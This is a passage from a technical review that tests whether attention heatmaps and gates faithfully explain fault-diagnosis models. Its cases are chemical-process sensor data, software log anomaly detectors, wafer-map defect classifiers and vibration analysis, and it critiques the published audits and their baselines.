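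These successes could have a simpler explanation. Apart from effects at the table's edges, M depends on the pattern of readings and not on which sensors produced them. The two convolutional layers apply the same function to every sensor, so two sensors with the same standardised reading produce the same activations, and the spatial branch uses one filter for the whole table. The network can learn that a particular sensor matters for a particular fault only in its later layers, which the map omits.

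The signal-energy objection applies here too. Ranking the 22 variables by how far they depart from normal, without any network, might have identified the same causes, but *SCCAM* doesn't include this comparison. The order of the rows also affects the attention values. With CBAM's usual 7 by 7 filter, the gate for variable 9, the reactor temperature, depends on variables 6 to 12 only because they are near it in the list.

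The team compared other explanation methods. Grad-CAM on a network with the same single-reading filters found the expected variable for Fault 11 but not for Fault 10. With 3 by 3 filters, it missed both. The internal weights of a multi-head attention model did not reliably identify the causes. These networks also used a different training objective, so the comparison doesn't show that CBAM caused the difference in results.

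The scores from Gravanis and colleagues provide an outside check for Fault 11. Shapley values ranked the reactor temperature first and the cooling valve second, while Integrated Gradients reversed the order. *SCCAM*'s result is therefore plausible, but its network could not have identified the valve, because the valve wasn't among its inputs.

### Attention that starts with a preference

Hayat, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework*, guide attention with prior scores for each sensor. The scores favour sensors that correlate with many others, carry information about the faults and have stable readings. They come from statistics of the training data, not from a diagram of the plant. The model adds the priors to the attention scores before the softmax, which in general gives item i the weight

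αᵢ = exp(uᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ + bⱼ)

where uᵢ is the learned score and bᵢ the prior. If two sensors have the same learned score but priors of 1 and −1, the first receives e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the second. A heatmap would show a strong preference that the network had not learned from the faults.

The published heatmaps concentrate on a small group of sensors, which Hayat and colleagues say reflects the priors. They also take the consistent ranking across test samples as evidence that these sensors are meaningful for diagnosis, but a fixed prior would produce the same consistency and could even hide a cause. A variable that correlates with many others probably responds to many faults, and an unstable reading may be the first sign of a random disturbance.

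It is also unclear how the heatmaps assign a weight to each sensor, because the paper's equations apply attention to time steps, after the convolution has combined the sensors.

Hayat and colleagues measured the framework's classification accuracy and confidence, but they did not compare its rankings with the simulated disturbances, so no hit rate is available. Accuracy was 94.3% with attention and 92.0% without it. Switching off the sensor-aware terms after training raised the calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.037 to 0.040. These figures may be optimistic because the team split overlapping windows at random between training and test data. They also caution that attention weights don't prove causal importance.

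### Almost the same weights for every fault

Ewuzie and colleagues added feature attention to an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, and adapted the model to classify Tennessee Eastman faults. They reported attention weights for six variables under each of 20 faults. The table shows the four largest weights for three of those faults.

| | Fault 3: temperature of feed D | Fault 6: loss of feed A | Fault 11: cooling water temperature |
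|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2% | 86% | 62% |
| Flow of feed D | 0.357 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| C in the reactor feed | 0.208 | 0.209 | 0.206 |
| Stripper steam flow | 0.172 | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| Separator temperature | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.166 |

The attention weights are nearly identical for a fault that the model almost always misses and one that it usually recognises. When the plant loses feed A, the largest weight is still on feed D. For Fault 11, the six reported weights add up to 0.978. If all the weights sum to 1, the reactor temperature and the other variables together account for the remaining 0.022.

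Ewuzie and colleagues took this consistency to confirm that the variables are critical for fault detection. But weights this consistent can't explain individual diagnoses, just as near-constant SE gates can't. A heatmap in the same paper also gives a different ranking, led by the separator level and the amounts of G and H in the product.

*RP-CATE* (2025) reports similar stability in an industrial model that predicts a quantity from three inputs. Its weights averaged 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29 and varied little between samples. The paper attributes this to the fixed mathematical relationship between the inputs and the target. If so, the weights could describe the model's general behaviour.

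### Comparing sensor rankings

Direct comparisons between attention and Shapley values are rare for industrial sensors, but *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* compared the two for patient monitoring. Both methods assigned high importance to heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. Their results partly differed for other variables. Shapley values gave more importance to some laboratory results, while attention sometimes gave more to vital signs that the hospital measured more often.

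The same bias could arise with data from the Tennessee Eastman process. Its composition measurements update only every 6 or 15 minutes, with an equally long delay, whereas temperatures and pressures are available continuously. Attention might therefore give more weight to a temperature that responds to a fault than to a composition measurement closer to the cause.

Removing sensor readings gives a more direct test of what a model uses. In the aircraft-engine study by Nguyen and colleagues, removing the highest-ranked readings changed predictions much more with Integrated Gradients than with attention. Restoring only the top 20% of readings to a blank input gave a prediction that differed from the original by about 12 cycles with Integrated Gradients, compared with 39 with attention. But the Integrated Gradients rankings from two separately trained recurrent networks had a correlation of only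 0.63, so a ranking that passes a removal test may still partly reflect one training run.

The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis* describes a removal test for *CDAF*, a channel and spatial attention model for marine diesel engines. Its developers hid the highlighted thermal variables to check whether they contributed to the diagnosis. The test does not show whether those variables are close to the cause of the fault.

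Deliberate attacks on an industrial test plant also provide a known answer, the component that each attack targeted. *ShaTS* (2025) compared Shapley rankings with these targets. Treating each process as one group identified the correct process in 19 cases, while calculating a value for every input and combining the values afterwards identified it in only 8. Grouping could also suit the Tennessee Eastman process's three reactor-cooling variables, which carry overlapping information.

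### Testing log detectors

Anomaly detectors search software systems' activity logs for sequences of events that indicate a failure. *Walk the Talk* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attention weights of such detectors help engineers understand an alarm. The researchers surveyed engineers at a large cloud provider, then defined "diagnostic faithfulness" as a combination of two properties.

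Diagnostic causality is whether attention points to the root cause. To measure it, the team ranked the events by attention and calculated HR@k, the share of cases in which a root-cause event was among the top k. Diagnostic consistency is whether the detector depends on the top-ranked event. The team removed that event and recorded the change in the detector's confidence. The support rate is the share of cases in which the event supported the detection. Only diagnostic consistency is faithfulness in the usual sense, because an explanation can be faithful even when the detector relies on a symptom rather than the root cause.

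Four existing detectors performed poorly on logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer. On average, the root cause was the top event in 13.7% of cases and among the top five in 41.1%. The average support rate was 61.3%. He et al. concluded that the detectors' results were untrustworthy.

Those averages are hard to judge without a random baseline. If a sequence contained 20 different events and one root cause, a random ranking would put the cause first 5% of the time and in the top five 25% of the time, but shorter sequences or repeated events would raise both figures. The support rate also needs a baseline, and it ignores the size of the change, as does the violation test for text and image models.

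The individual results show why the two tasks need separate scores. Among the existing detectors, NeuralLog placed the root cause in the top five most often on Thunderbird (53.5%) but had the lowest support rate (40.4%). Its attention could help an engineer find the cause, even though removing the top event usually didn't weaken the alarm.

The paper's description of the support rate appears to be wrong. It says that a rise in confidence after an event is removed indicates support, but removing an event that supports an alarm should lower confidence. The paper's training method rewards a fall in confidence and increases the support rate, so the rate presumably counts falls.

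### How FaithLog changes attention

He and colleagues then built FaithLog, a detector with two additions to its training. The first, causality-guided attention, subtracts a negative attention component from a positive one, so that an event can count against being the cause. A separate part of the network, the locator, gives each event a root-cause score L(e) and learns by minimising

max(0, 1 + highest L(e) in a normal sequence − highest L(e) in an anomalous sequence)

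This penalty is zero when the top event in the anomalous sequence scores at least 1 point higher than any event in the normal one. Another term moves the attention weights closer to the locator's scores.

The locator's formula requires only that sequences be labeled as normal or anomalous, so the locator can be trained on logs in which nobody has marked the causes. But it can't distinguish a cause from an effect that reliably follows it. If every disk failure produces an error and then a restart message, and neither occurs in normal logs, the restart message can satisfy the formula as well as the error can.

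The second addition is consistency training. The detector calculates its confidence p, removes the event with the most attention and calculates a new confidence p′. Training reduces

1 + p′ − p

which rewards a large fall in confidence. The expression reaches zero only when removing one event takes the confidence from 1 to 0. This strengthens the link between attention and output, but it also encourages the detector to depend on a single event. If the logging system loses that event, the detector could miss the failure.

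The table compares FaithLog with the average of the four existing detectors on two public data sets and one industrial system.

| Data | Root cause ranked first: existing | Root cause ranked first: FaithLog | Support rate: existing | Support rate: FaithLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 37.8% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 88.6% |
| Thunderbird | 13.7% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| System A (industrial) | 48.1% | 58.4% | 60.7% | 83.3% |

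FaithLog also beat the best existing detector on both measures in every data set. But its advantage in finding root causes was smaller on the industrial system, where the best existing detector ranked the root cause first in 52.5% of cases. On Thunderbird, the event FaithLog ranked first was not the root cause about two thirds of the time.

FaithLog trained on almost the same operation that the test uses, which makes its higher support rate weaker evidence. Removing several events, or comparing attention with a gradient ranking, would test whether the improvement extends beyond the top event. The hit rate is less tied to training, but the paper doesn't describe how the team identified the root causes. It also doesn't test the two additions separately or report detection accuracy, so we can't tell which addition helped or whether FaithLog detects failures as well as the other systems.

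### From log events to sensors

The hit rate can be applied to sensor data with almost no changes. For each Tennessee Eastman fault, an engineer could list the measured variables closest to the disturbance before looking at any attention map, then calculate HR@1 and HR@5 over all the test windows. If one of 22 variables is correct, random rankings average 4.5% for HR@1 and 22.7% for HR@5. With a second list of variables that respond further downstream, the engineer could measure how often attention highlights a symptom instead.

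FaithLog's locator would be less useful for identifying the causes of faults in a plant. It could learn to recognise variables that behave differently during faults, but many variables do so only in response to the fault. The simulator's record of the disturbance could be a better training target, provided the engineer tests the model on faults whose causes it has not seen.

The consistency test needs the most adaptation. Deleting one event leaves a shorter log that may still look normal, but a deleted sensor reading needs a realistic replacement. Even the sensor's average may be unrealistic, since an average temperature may be impossible while the cooling valve is fully open. With a simulator, the engineer can repeat the run with the same random noise but no fault, then copy one sensor's readings from that run into the faulty one. Copying all three reactor-cooling variables together would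 avoid some impossible combinations and prevent two of them from masking the effect of replacing the third.

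## Evidence from visual inspection of products

People can often see and outline the defect in an inspection image, so researchers can compare a heatmap with the damaged area pixel by pixel. Most of the evidence on attention modules in this field comes from silicon wafers. Semiconductor makers test every chip on a wafer, and the pattern of failures can indicate which production step went wrong. The standard public collection, WM-811K, holds 811,457 wafer maps, of which 172,950 have labels. Eight labels name a pattern, such as Center, Donut, Edge-Ring or Scratch, and the ninth, None, means the failures form no pattern.

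### CBAM wafer classifiers

Khatun, Al Farid and colleagues (2026), in *CBAM-enhanced lightweight CNN for wafer map defect classification*, built a small network for 26-by-26-pixel wafer maps, with a CBAM module after each of its two pooling steps. Accuracy was 99.88% with the modules and 98.11% without them. The team writes that the modules' attention heatmaps provide "built-in interpretability", but their explanation figure shows Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients maps instead of the modules' gates. From these maps they conclude that the classifier relies on the defects rather than background cues. They also report that insertion, deletion and weight-randomisation tests behaved as expected, but they give no scores.

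The gates would be hard to read in any case, because each module adds its output to its input. An activation A leaves the module as

Y = A + s g A = (1 + s g) A

where g is the channel gate and s the spatial gate. The module can therefore at most double an activation and can never suppress one. As with the skip connections in residual networks, a heatmap of the gates would exaggerate the contrast between positions.

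The accuracy figure may also be unreliable. Only one of the 14,366 labelled maps of the right size was a Donut, and Khatun and colleagues used an autoencoder to expand that class to 2,002 maps. They state that the test set contains only real wafers, but they report a recall of 1.00 for Donut, and a single real wafer can't be in both the training set and the test set. The counts suggest that the test set included synthetic wafers, in which case the network may have been tested on variants of its own training examples.

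Other wafer studies also use accuracy as their evidence. *A Feature Pyramid Residual Network with Attention Mechanism* (2024) uses CBAM to recognise several patterns on one wafer. *An attention-augmented convolutional neural network with focal loss* applies channel and spatial attention to the same kind of task and reports 98.66% accuracy. *COFA counterfactual attention framework for trustworthy wafer map* (2025) reports beating SE and CBAM by over 5%.

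When wafer studies show heatmaps, these often come from Grad-CAM. *Wafer defect recognition method based on multi-scale feature fusion* labels its Grad-CAM pictures "attention maps", which makes them easy to mistake for gates. *Enhancing Confidence and Interpretability of a CNN-Based Wafer Defect Classification Model* reports that its maps tended to mark the centre of the defect when the predicted label was right, and nearby noise or edges when it was wrong. An operator could use this pattern to catch errors, but only if someone first counted how often it holds.

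### An audit of four networks

Jia and colleagues put scores on such heatmaps in May 2026. They resized the labelled WM-811K maps to 64 by 64 pixels and kept all wafers from one production lot in the same part of the data. They then trained four kinds of network, three times each from different random starts:

- ResNet-18 with a CBAM module after each of its four stages
- DenseNet-121, a convolutional network without attention
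- Swin-Tiny, a transformer that attends within small windows and shrinks its feature maps stage by stage, as convolutional networks do
- ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer in which every part of the image can attend to every other part

The team used Grad-CAM for the first three networks and Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny, choosing the method they considered most natural for each. They scored the maps on 594 test wafers per network, spread evenly over the nine classes.

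### How Attention Rollout works

ViT-Tiny cuts the wafer map into 256 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers. It also adds a class token. Each of its 12 layers updates every token with information from all the tokens, using softmax attention weights. The classifier uses only the class token, which has accumulated information from the patches across the layers.

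Attention Rollout follows these weights back from the class token to the patches, much as Kim and colleagues traced attention through their water-pump model. For layer l, it averages the weights over the layer's parallel attention heads to get a matrix Āₗ, then mixes that with the identity matrix I:

Âₗ = ½ Āₗ + ½ I

The identity matrix again stands for the skip connection. The method then multiplies the layers together,

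Rₗ = Âₗ Rₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I

and the class token's row of the last R is the heatmap.

In a two-layer example with patches A and B, B gives 80% of its first-layer attention to A and 20% to itself, while A and the class token attend only to themselves. After averaging with the identity matrix, B's row is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. In the second layer, the class token attends only to B, so after the same averaging its row is 0.5 for itself and 0.5 for B. Rollout gives A a score of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and B a score of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The last layer's weights alone would highlight only B, although some of the information in B came from A.

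The method shares some of the limitations of gates. It gives one map for all classes and leaves out what the network does to the tokens between attention steps. It also assumes that the skip connection always carries half of the information.

### A heatmap that hardly changes

Balanced accuracy, the share of correct labels in each class averaged over the classes, suits these data because about 85% of the labelled wafers belong to the class None. The table shows averages over the three training runs.

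| Network and map | Balanced accuracy | Correlation with failed chips | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.037 | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.015 | 0.525 | 0.511 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.822 | 0.042 | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.799 | 0.318 | 0.211 | 0.693 |

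The CBAM network was one of the two most accurate, but its heatmaps were nearly identical for every input. The examples from all nine classes had the same bright patch in the upper left corner, so the heatmaps can't explain individual labels any more than constant gates can. They did well on a stability test, with an average similarity of 0.834 between the heatmaps from before and after the team rotated, shifted or added noise to the wafers. However, heatmaps that don't depend on the wafer will tend to be stable under such changes.

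As a chance baseline, Jia and colleagues also deleted pixels in random order, using one training run per network. The CBAM network's deletion score was 0.486 with Grad-CAM and 0.498 with the random order, so the heatmap was barely better than chance at finding the pixels that mattered. Removing the 10% of pixels that the heatmap ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.046, compared with 0.492 for Rollout on ViT-Tiny.

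The deletion scores barely changed, to 0.499 for the CBAM network and 0.216 for ViT-Tiny, when the team kept only the 140 wafers that all four networks labelled correctly. This suggests that ViT-Tiny's good score is not explained by its being the weakest classifier of the four. A weak classifier might depend on fewer pixels, which would make its deletion score look good.

### Four values for a whole wafer

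The architecture probably explains much of the failure. The reported parameter count, 11,219,793, exactly matches that of a standard ResNet-18 with one input channel, nine classes and a standard CBAM module after each stage. Such a network reduces a 64-by-64 map to 2 by 2 positions in its last stage, where the team computed Grad-CAM. The heatmap then has four values, each stretched over a quarter of the wafer. A central cluster and a complete ring each touch all four quarters, so four values cannot outline either one.

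The four positions aren't limited to information from their own quarters either. By the last stage of a ResNet-18, each position can draw on an area 435 pixels wide, far wider than the whole wafer map. The network averages the four positions and computes the class score from the averages with a single layer of weights, so Grad-CAM's four values add up to the class score, apart from a constant, before it sets negative totals to zero. Grad-CAM divides the score correctly among the positions, but it can still fail to explain the input because it can't show which chips supplied the evidence at each position.

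### What RISE finds in the same network

RISE, which ranks pixels by hiding random parts of the input, gave very different results for the same networks. The table shows deletion scores from one training run per network. "Own method" means Grad-CAM or, for ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout. The last column uses a blurred copy of the wafer map instead of zeros.

| Network | Random order | Own method | RISE | Own method, blur |
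|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM | 0.498 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.508 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.475 | 0.440 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.480 | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

For the CBAM network, RISE lowered the deletion score from 0.486 to 0.091 and raised the insertion score from 0.531 to 0.858. The network therefore depends on pixels that RISE can locate and Grad-CAM misses. The test's use of zeros favours RISE, but that can't explain why Grad-CAM did no better than a random order. RISE needs 4,000 runs of the network per wafer, so Jia and colleagues recommend it for checking heatmaps offline.

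### The native-readout hypothesis

Jia and colleagues explain Attention Rollout's lead with what they call the native-readout hypothesis: under a given test, a method's faithfulness is limited by how far it is from the calculation that produces the network's decision. Rollout is close because it uses the attention weights directly, patch by patch, whereas Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients, usually on a coarser grid.

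The RISE results support part of this. With RISE applied to all four networks, the deletion scores fell between 0.091 and 0.130, so the large gaps in the first table came mainly from the explanation methods rather than the networks. But RISE, which uses no information from inside the network, also beat Rollout on ViT-Tiny. Jia and colleagues accept that following the network's calculation closely doesn't make a method the best.

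They then tried to find out which property of Rollout helps. On ViT-Tiny, the last layer's attention alone had a deletion score of 0.367, compared with 0.211 for Rollout and 0.492 for Grad-CAM. From these scores, they attribute about 42% of Rollout's lead over Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks to reading attention directly and 52% to combining all the layers.

The first share rests on a doubtful comparison. ViT-Tiny classifies from the class token alone, so the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the score. If the team took gradients at that layer's output, they were zero for every patch. The only Grad-CAM map they show for ViT-Tiny is blank. A blank map ranks the pixels arbitrarily, which would explain why Grad-CAM scored about the same as a random order. The comparison would then show only that Grad-CAM was applied at a layer where it can't work.

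The hypothesis also implies that CBAM's gates should be a better explanation than Grad-CAM, because the gates are part of the network's calculation. Yet Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM because they saw no explicit signal in the convolutional networks that routes information to the decision. That choice is defensible, since gates only rescale activations, but the audit leaves open whether the gates would be the better explanation.

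### Blur, zeros and the shape of the wafer

When deleted pixels were blurred instead of set to zero, the CBAM network had the best deletion score, 0.559 (lower is better), while ViT-Tiny's rose from 0.221 to 0.693. Jia and colleagues suggest that a compact cluster of failed chips partly survives blurring, so correctly marking the cluster improves a map's score only slightly.

This reversal is weak evidence for Grad-CAM because the team didn't run a random order or RISE with blur, so 0.559 could be no better than chance. Blurring also produces values between "working" and "failed" that never occur in a wafer map, and the four networks may react to them differently. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that such tests also depend on the size of the removed pieces and on which class's confidence is measured.

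Zeros are a more natural choice for wafers, because zero already means "no chip here". But deleting chips this way also changes the wafer's layout, which carries information about the label. Tolani (2026), in *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, trained the same kind of convolutional network separately on four versions of 25,513 wafer maps with defect patterns. The table shows the F1 score averaged over the eight classes and the individual scores for two of them.

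| Information in the map | All classes | Edge-Ring | Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only, all chips shown as working | 0.383 | 0.900 | 0.207 |
| Layout and number of failures | 0.580 | 0.892 | 0.276 |
| Also their rough distance from the centre | 0.744 | 0.943 | 0.348 |
| Original map | 0.856 | 0.972 | 0.699 |

A network could recognise Edge-Ring almost as well without any failed chips in its input. Tolani suggests that wafers with certain layouts may be prone to certain defects. As with any retraining test, the scores show only what information is available, but if the CBAM network relied on layout, a faithful heatmap would mark the wafer's edge and correlate poorly with the failed chips. Jia and colleagues noticed recurring bright spots along the wafer's edge in ViT-Tiny's maps and thought the network was probably responding to the boundary. The correlation of 0.037 is therefore weaker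 evidence against Grad-CAM than Grad-CAM's tie with the random order.

A working chip would be a better replacement because it removes the failure, keeps the layout and leaves a map that could have come from a real wafer. Testers could then add a second comparison that deletes the failed chips first, without using a heatmap. The same edit would check the claim by Khatun and colleagues about background cues. If their network still classified the pattern correctly after every failed chip was replaced with a working one, it would be using the layout.

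### Photographs with outlined defects

The audit's second data set, MVTec AD, has 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of object and surface, with an outline of every defect. Jia and colleagues trained the same four kinds of network, each pretrained on ImageNet, once each to label images as good or defective. Here they measured overlap as the intersection over union between the defect and the brighter half of the heatmap.

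| Network | Overlap, own method | Deletion, own method | Deletion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM | 0.133 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.102 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.141 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.244 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped most with the defects but had the worst deletion score, while the CBAM network's maps had the best deletion score but overlapped much less. Jia and colleagues infer that ViT-Tiny's attention covers the defect without ranking the pixels that the network uses. The CBAM network may rely partly on the defect's surroundings. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that such reliance would lower the overlap of even a faithful map.

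Both scores are hard to judge without a random baseline, which the team didn't report for these photographs. Keeping half of the pixels also keeps the maximum overlap low. If a defect covers 10% of the image, a map that includes all of it scores 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, and a random map scores about 0.05/0.55 = 0.09. An overlap of 0.133 could be fairly good or close to chance, depending on the size of the defects.

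The deletion scores have a different problem, because the network's label is usually "defective" and blanking out part of a product may look like damage. The DenseNet-121 results with RISE fit this explanation. The deletion score was 0.938 and the insertion score 0.937, so the predicted probability evidently stayed high whichever pixels were visible. Each network was also trained only once, so the MVTec AD results are mainly a reason not to assume that the wafer ranking holds for other products.

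### The gates are still untested

The audit is the most careful test so far of heatmaps from a CBAM inspection network, but it scored Grad-CAM computed after the last CBAM module, not the gates. The gates appear only in a picture of one Center wafer, where the gates of the second and third modules form coarse patches about a quarter the size of the wafer. The supplement adds tests with random orders, other ways of reading ViT-Tiny and different amounts of deletion, but it doesn't test the gates either.

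The audit also didn't include a ResNet-18 without CBAM, so it can't show whether the modules improved or worsened the heatmaps or the accuracy. DenseNet-121 reached the same balanced accuracy without attention, but it differs from ResNet-18 in many other ways.

Both gaps would take little work to fill, since the team has published its code. In a standard ResNet-18, the first CBAM module has 16 by 16 spatial gates for a wafer map of this size, one for every 4 by 4 pixels. ViT-Tiny's patches form the same grid, so deleting pixels in the order of those gates would compare CBAM's attention with Attention Rollout at equal resolution. Training the same ResNet-18 without the modules would isolate their effect.

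### Other maps scored against defects

Heatmaps from a convolutional wafer classifier can match the defect if they are detailed enough. *ABIGX* (2023) trained such a network on four WM-811K patterns and compared heatmaps from several explanation methods with pixels marked as the root cause. Plain gradients scored 0.571, Integrated Gradients 0.814 and the paper's own method 0.839. The methods ranked in the same order on deletion, where lower scores are better, with 0.236, 0.052 and 0.040.

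Part of the advantage of Integrated Gradients may come from the input values. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline. If the data code a working chip as 1 and a failed chip as 2, and the baseline is zero, failed chips start with twice the weight of working ones. This is similar to the signal-energy objection to vibration maps, and deleting failed chips first would again be the right comparison.

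In *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026) used the outlines for training as well as scoring. They classified photographs of bottles from MVTec AD and took the average activation at each location of the last convolutional layer as the network's attention map. Their score is the chance that a random defect pixel ranks above a random normal one, so 0.5 means no information. After ordinary training on the real photographs, the maps all gave little information about where the defect was, scoring 0.464 for ResNet-50, 0.563 for MobileNetV2 and 0.552 for EfficientNet-B0, whose standard design includes SE blocks.

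The team then added a training penalty for maps that differ from the outlines. ResNet-50's score rose to 0.550, and EfficientNet-B0's rose from 0.531 to 0.627 when the training data also included synthetic defects. Classification didn't change significantly in any network. Grad-CAM maps improved much less, from 0.752 to 0.772 for that EfficientNet-B0, which is within the variation between runs. A network can reduce such a penalty by changing channels that later layers hardly use, so the trained map may look better without the decision depending more on the defect. A deletion test could have checked whether the decision did depend more on it, but the team didn't run one. Each run also scored the maps on only 9 to 12 defective bottles.

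PatchCore, a method without a classifier, located the defect far better than any of these maps, scoring 0.983. It stores features from patches of good bottles and flags the patches of a new photograph that resemble none of them. An inspector who wants to locate the damage should probably use a map of this kind, but it can't show why a separate classifier rejected the bottle.

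## Attention constrained by physics or prior knowledge

A channel gate is hard to interpret partly because nobody knows in advance what its channel responds to. Some researchers avoid this problem by splitting the signal into known frequency bands, or computing known statistics, before an attention module weights them. Others constrain the weights, for example with correlations between sensors and faults. These designs give a weight some of its meaning by construction, but not all of them connect that weight to the prediction.

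### What a named band settles

Suppose a network for the Case Western recordings splits each signal into two bands, 0 to 2 kHz and 2 to 4 kHz, and multiplies the measured strength of each band by a gate. For an outer-race fault, both strengths are 2 and the gates are 0.2 and 0.9. The higher gate refers to a physical quantity, the vibration between 2 and 4 kHz, and a specialist would approve of it because this bearing rings in that band after each impact.

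The next layer then computes the outer-race score with a weight of 3 for the lower band and 0 for the upper one:

score = 3 × 0.2 × 2 + 0 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.2

The upper band contributes nothing to the score, which stays at 1.2 if an engineer filters the band out and keeps the gates fixed. The engineer can therefore tell from the band's name what the gate refers to, but not how much the prediction depends on that band.

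The upper band can still influence the label indirectly, because a module usually computes each gate from all the bands. If filtering out the upper band raises the lower band's gate from 0.2 to 0.4, the score doubles to 2.4. A removal test should therefore run once with the original gates and once with recomputed ones.

### Kurtosis and energy of separated bands

In *Physics-Informed Multi-Scale Network with Loss-Guided Curriculum Learning for Robust Fault Diagnosis*, Bao, Yi and colleagues (2026) split each vibration signal into four bands with variational mode decomposition, an algorithm for finding narrow bands that add up to the original signal. They intend the bands to hold slow shaft vibration, structural resonance, the ringing from fault impacts, and noise.

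Their attention module computes two numbers for each band. One is the root mean square, which measures energy. The other is kurtosis, which measures how far the signal is concentrated in rare bursts:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / [average of (x − μ)²]²

Here x is a reading and μ is the band's average. A steady sine wave has a kurtosis of 1.5, Gaussian noise has 3, and a sine wave present only a tenth of the time has 15. Two dense layers and a sigmoid turn the eight numbers into four gates. The two formulas are fixed, and training sets the weights of the dense layers.

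The gate therefore responds to energy and impulsiveness, so it is more specific than an ordinary SE gate. But kurtosis does not depend on when the bursts occur, so a loose part that knocks at random can have the same kurtosis as a damaged bearing that knocks 107 times a second. The algorithm also sets the bands' centre frequencies separately for each signal, so the same band name can refer to different frequencies in different signals.

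Across 100 test recordings, the third band had the highest average kurtosis (8.53), and the new module gave it an average gate of 0.43, compared with 0.19 for the first band and 0.04 for the fourth. An SE block gave the third band 0.15 and gave 0.44 to the second band, which had the most energy. When noise and shaft-like vibration were added, each as strong as the signal, accuracy was 99.49% with the new module, 89.15% with the SE block and 91.23% without attention.

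This is a large gain, but it doesn't show which band the network uses. For one outer-race recording, the third band's envelope spectrum peaked at the characteristic frequency, so the band contained evidence of the fault. But the convolutions after the module mix all four bands, and Bao and colleagues didn't remove a band to see whether the diagnosis changed.

The published equation also limits how the gates can vary. With eight inputs and the chosen reduction factor of 8, the first dense layer produces a single number h, which can't be negative. Each gate is then

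gₖ = σ(cₖ h)

where cₖ is a learned constant for band k. A band with a larger constant never has a lower gate than one with a smaller constant, so the order of the four gates would be the same for healthy and faulty recordings. The network that the team trained may differ from the equation, because its reported size changes by thousands of parameters when the reduction factor changes, and the equation contains only a few dozen weights.

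### Wavelet bands

A wavelet is a short oscillation that a network can use as a filter. Stretching it by a scale a lowers the frequency to which it responds:

f = f₀ / (a Δt)

where f₀ is the wavelet's centre frequency at scale 1 and Δt the time between readings. With f₀ = 0.8 and 12,000 readings per second, a scale of 3.2 corresponds to 3,000 Hz. A weight on that filter's output therefore refers to vibration around 3 kHz.

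*AHWCN* (2025) describes a network that splits the signal with a hierarchy of wavelet filters and weights the results with a time-frequency attention module. The network reached 98.33% and 98.24% accuracy on two data sets. The paper also reports that it locates fault impacts in time and characteristic frequencies in the spectrum, which makes its explanations plausible. Deleting the bands in order of weight would show whether the diagnosis depends on them.

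AHWCN also combines its attention weights with gradients, which add information about sensitivity that the weights lack. Such combinations did much better than attention alone in the violation tests on text and images. But AHWCN uses the combination to help the network learn links between channels, so better accuracy wouldn't show that the combined scores are faithful.

If training can change the wavelets, a filter may drift from its intended band. *Physics-inspired multiwavelet KAN* (2026) checks for this and reports that the learned scales stay close to their theoretical values. The weights that combine its wavelets vary between fault categories, so they avoid the problem of constant gates. The network reached 92.05% accuracy on a public bearing data set with noise ten times as powerful as the signal. None of these results measures how much a diagnosis depends on one wavelet.

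*An interpretable wavelet-based spectrum augmentation network* has the same gap. Its first layer strengthens frequency components that contain fault information and passes the resulting spectrum to an ordinary diagnostic network, which may or may not use those components.

### Class-specific weights on named indicators

*A fault diagnosis method with continuous frequency-band indicator embedding* (Du, Tong and Jiang, 2026) weights statistics instead of frequency bands. Its network passes the signal through 600 band-pass filters and keeps each filter's largest output to form a simulated spectrum. It slides a window along this spectrum and computes 14 standard indicators at every position. These indicators form 14 channels, and the squared spectrum is the fifteenth.

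A small network computes one weight for each of the 15 channels. A high weight corresponds to a particular statistic, but the weight applies at every frequency, so it doesn't show whether the evidence lies near 1 kHz or 3 kHz.

The team calls the list of 15 weights a mask and trains it to differ between classes. For a recording with mask m, training adds the penalty

max(0, d(m, m₊) − d(m, m₋) + ξ)

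where m₊ is the mask of a recording from the same class, m₋ that of one from another class, d the distance between two masks, and ξ the required margin. The penalty is zero when the masks of different classes are far enough apart.

Class-specific masks are therefore partly a product of the penalty. The penalty would be just as low if the inner-race and outer-race masks were swapped, because it doesn't measure whether the indicators suit the fault. Minimising the classification error can favour useful indicators, but a difference between two masks is weak evidence that the indicators caused the difference in labels. Du and colleagues also found that the most discriminating indicators varied between data sets, and concluded that these indicators depend more on the data set than on the fault category.

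The classifier can also bypass the mask, because it receives the unweighted spectrum alongside the 15 weighted channels. Removing the mask and its penalty lowered accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points in the noise tests and about 2 in the tests at new speeds, so most of the performance doesn't require the mask.

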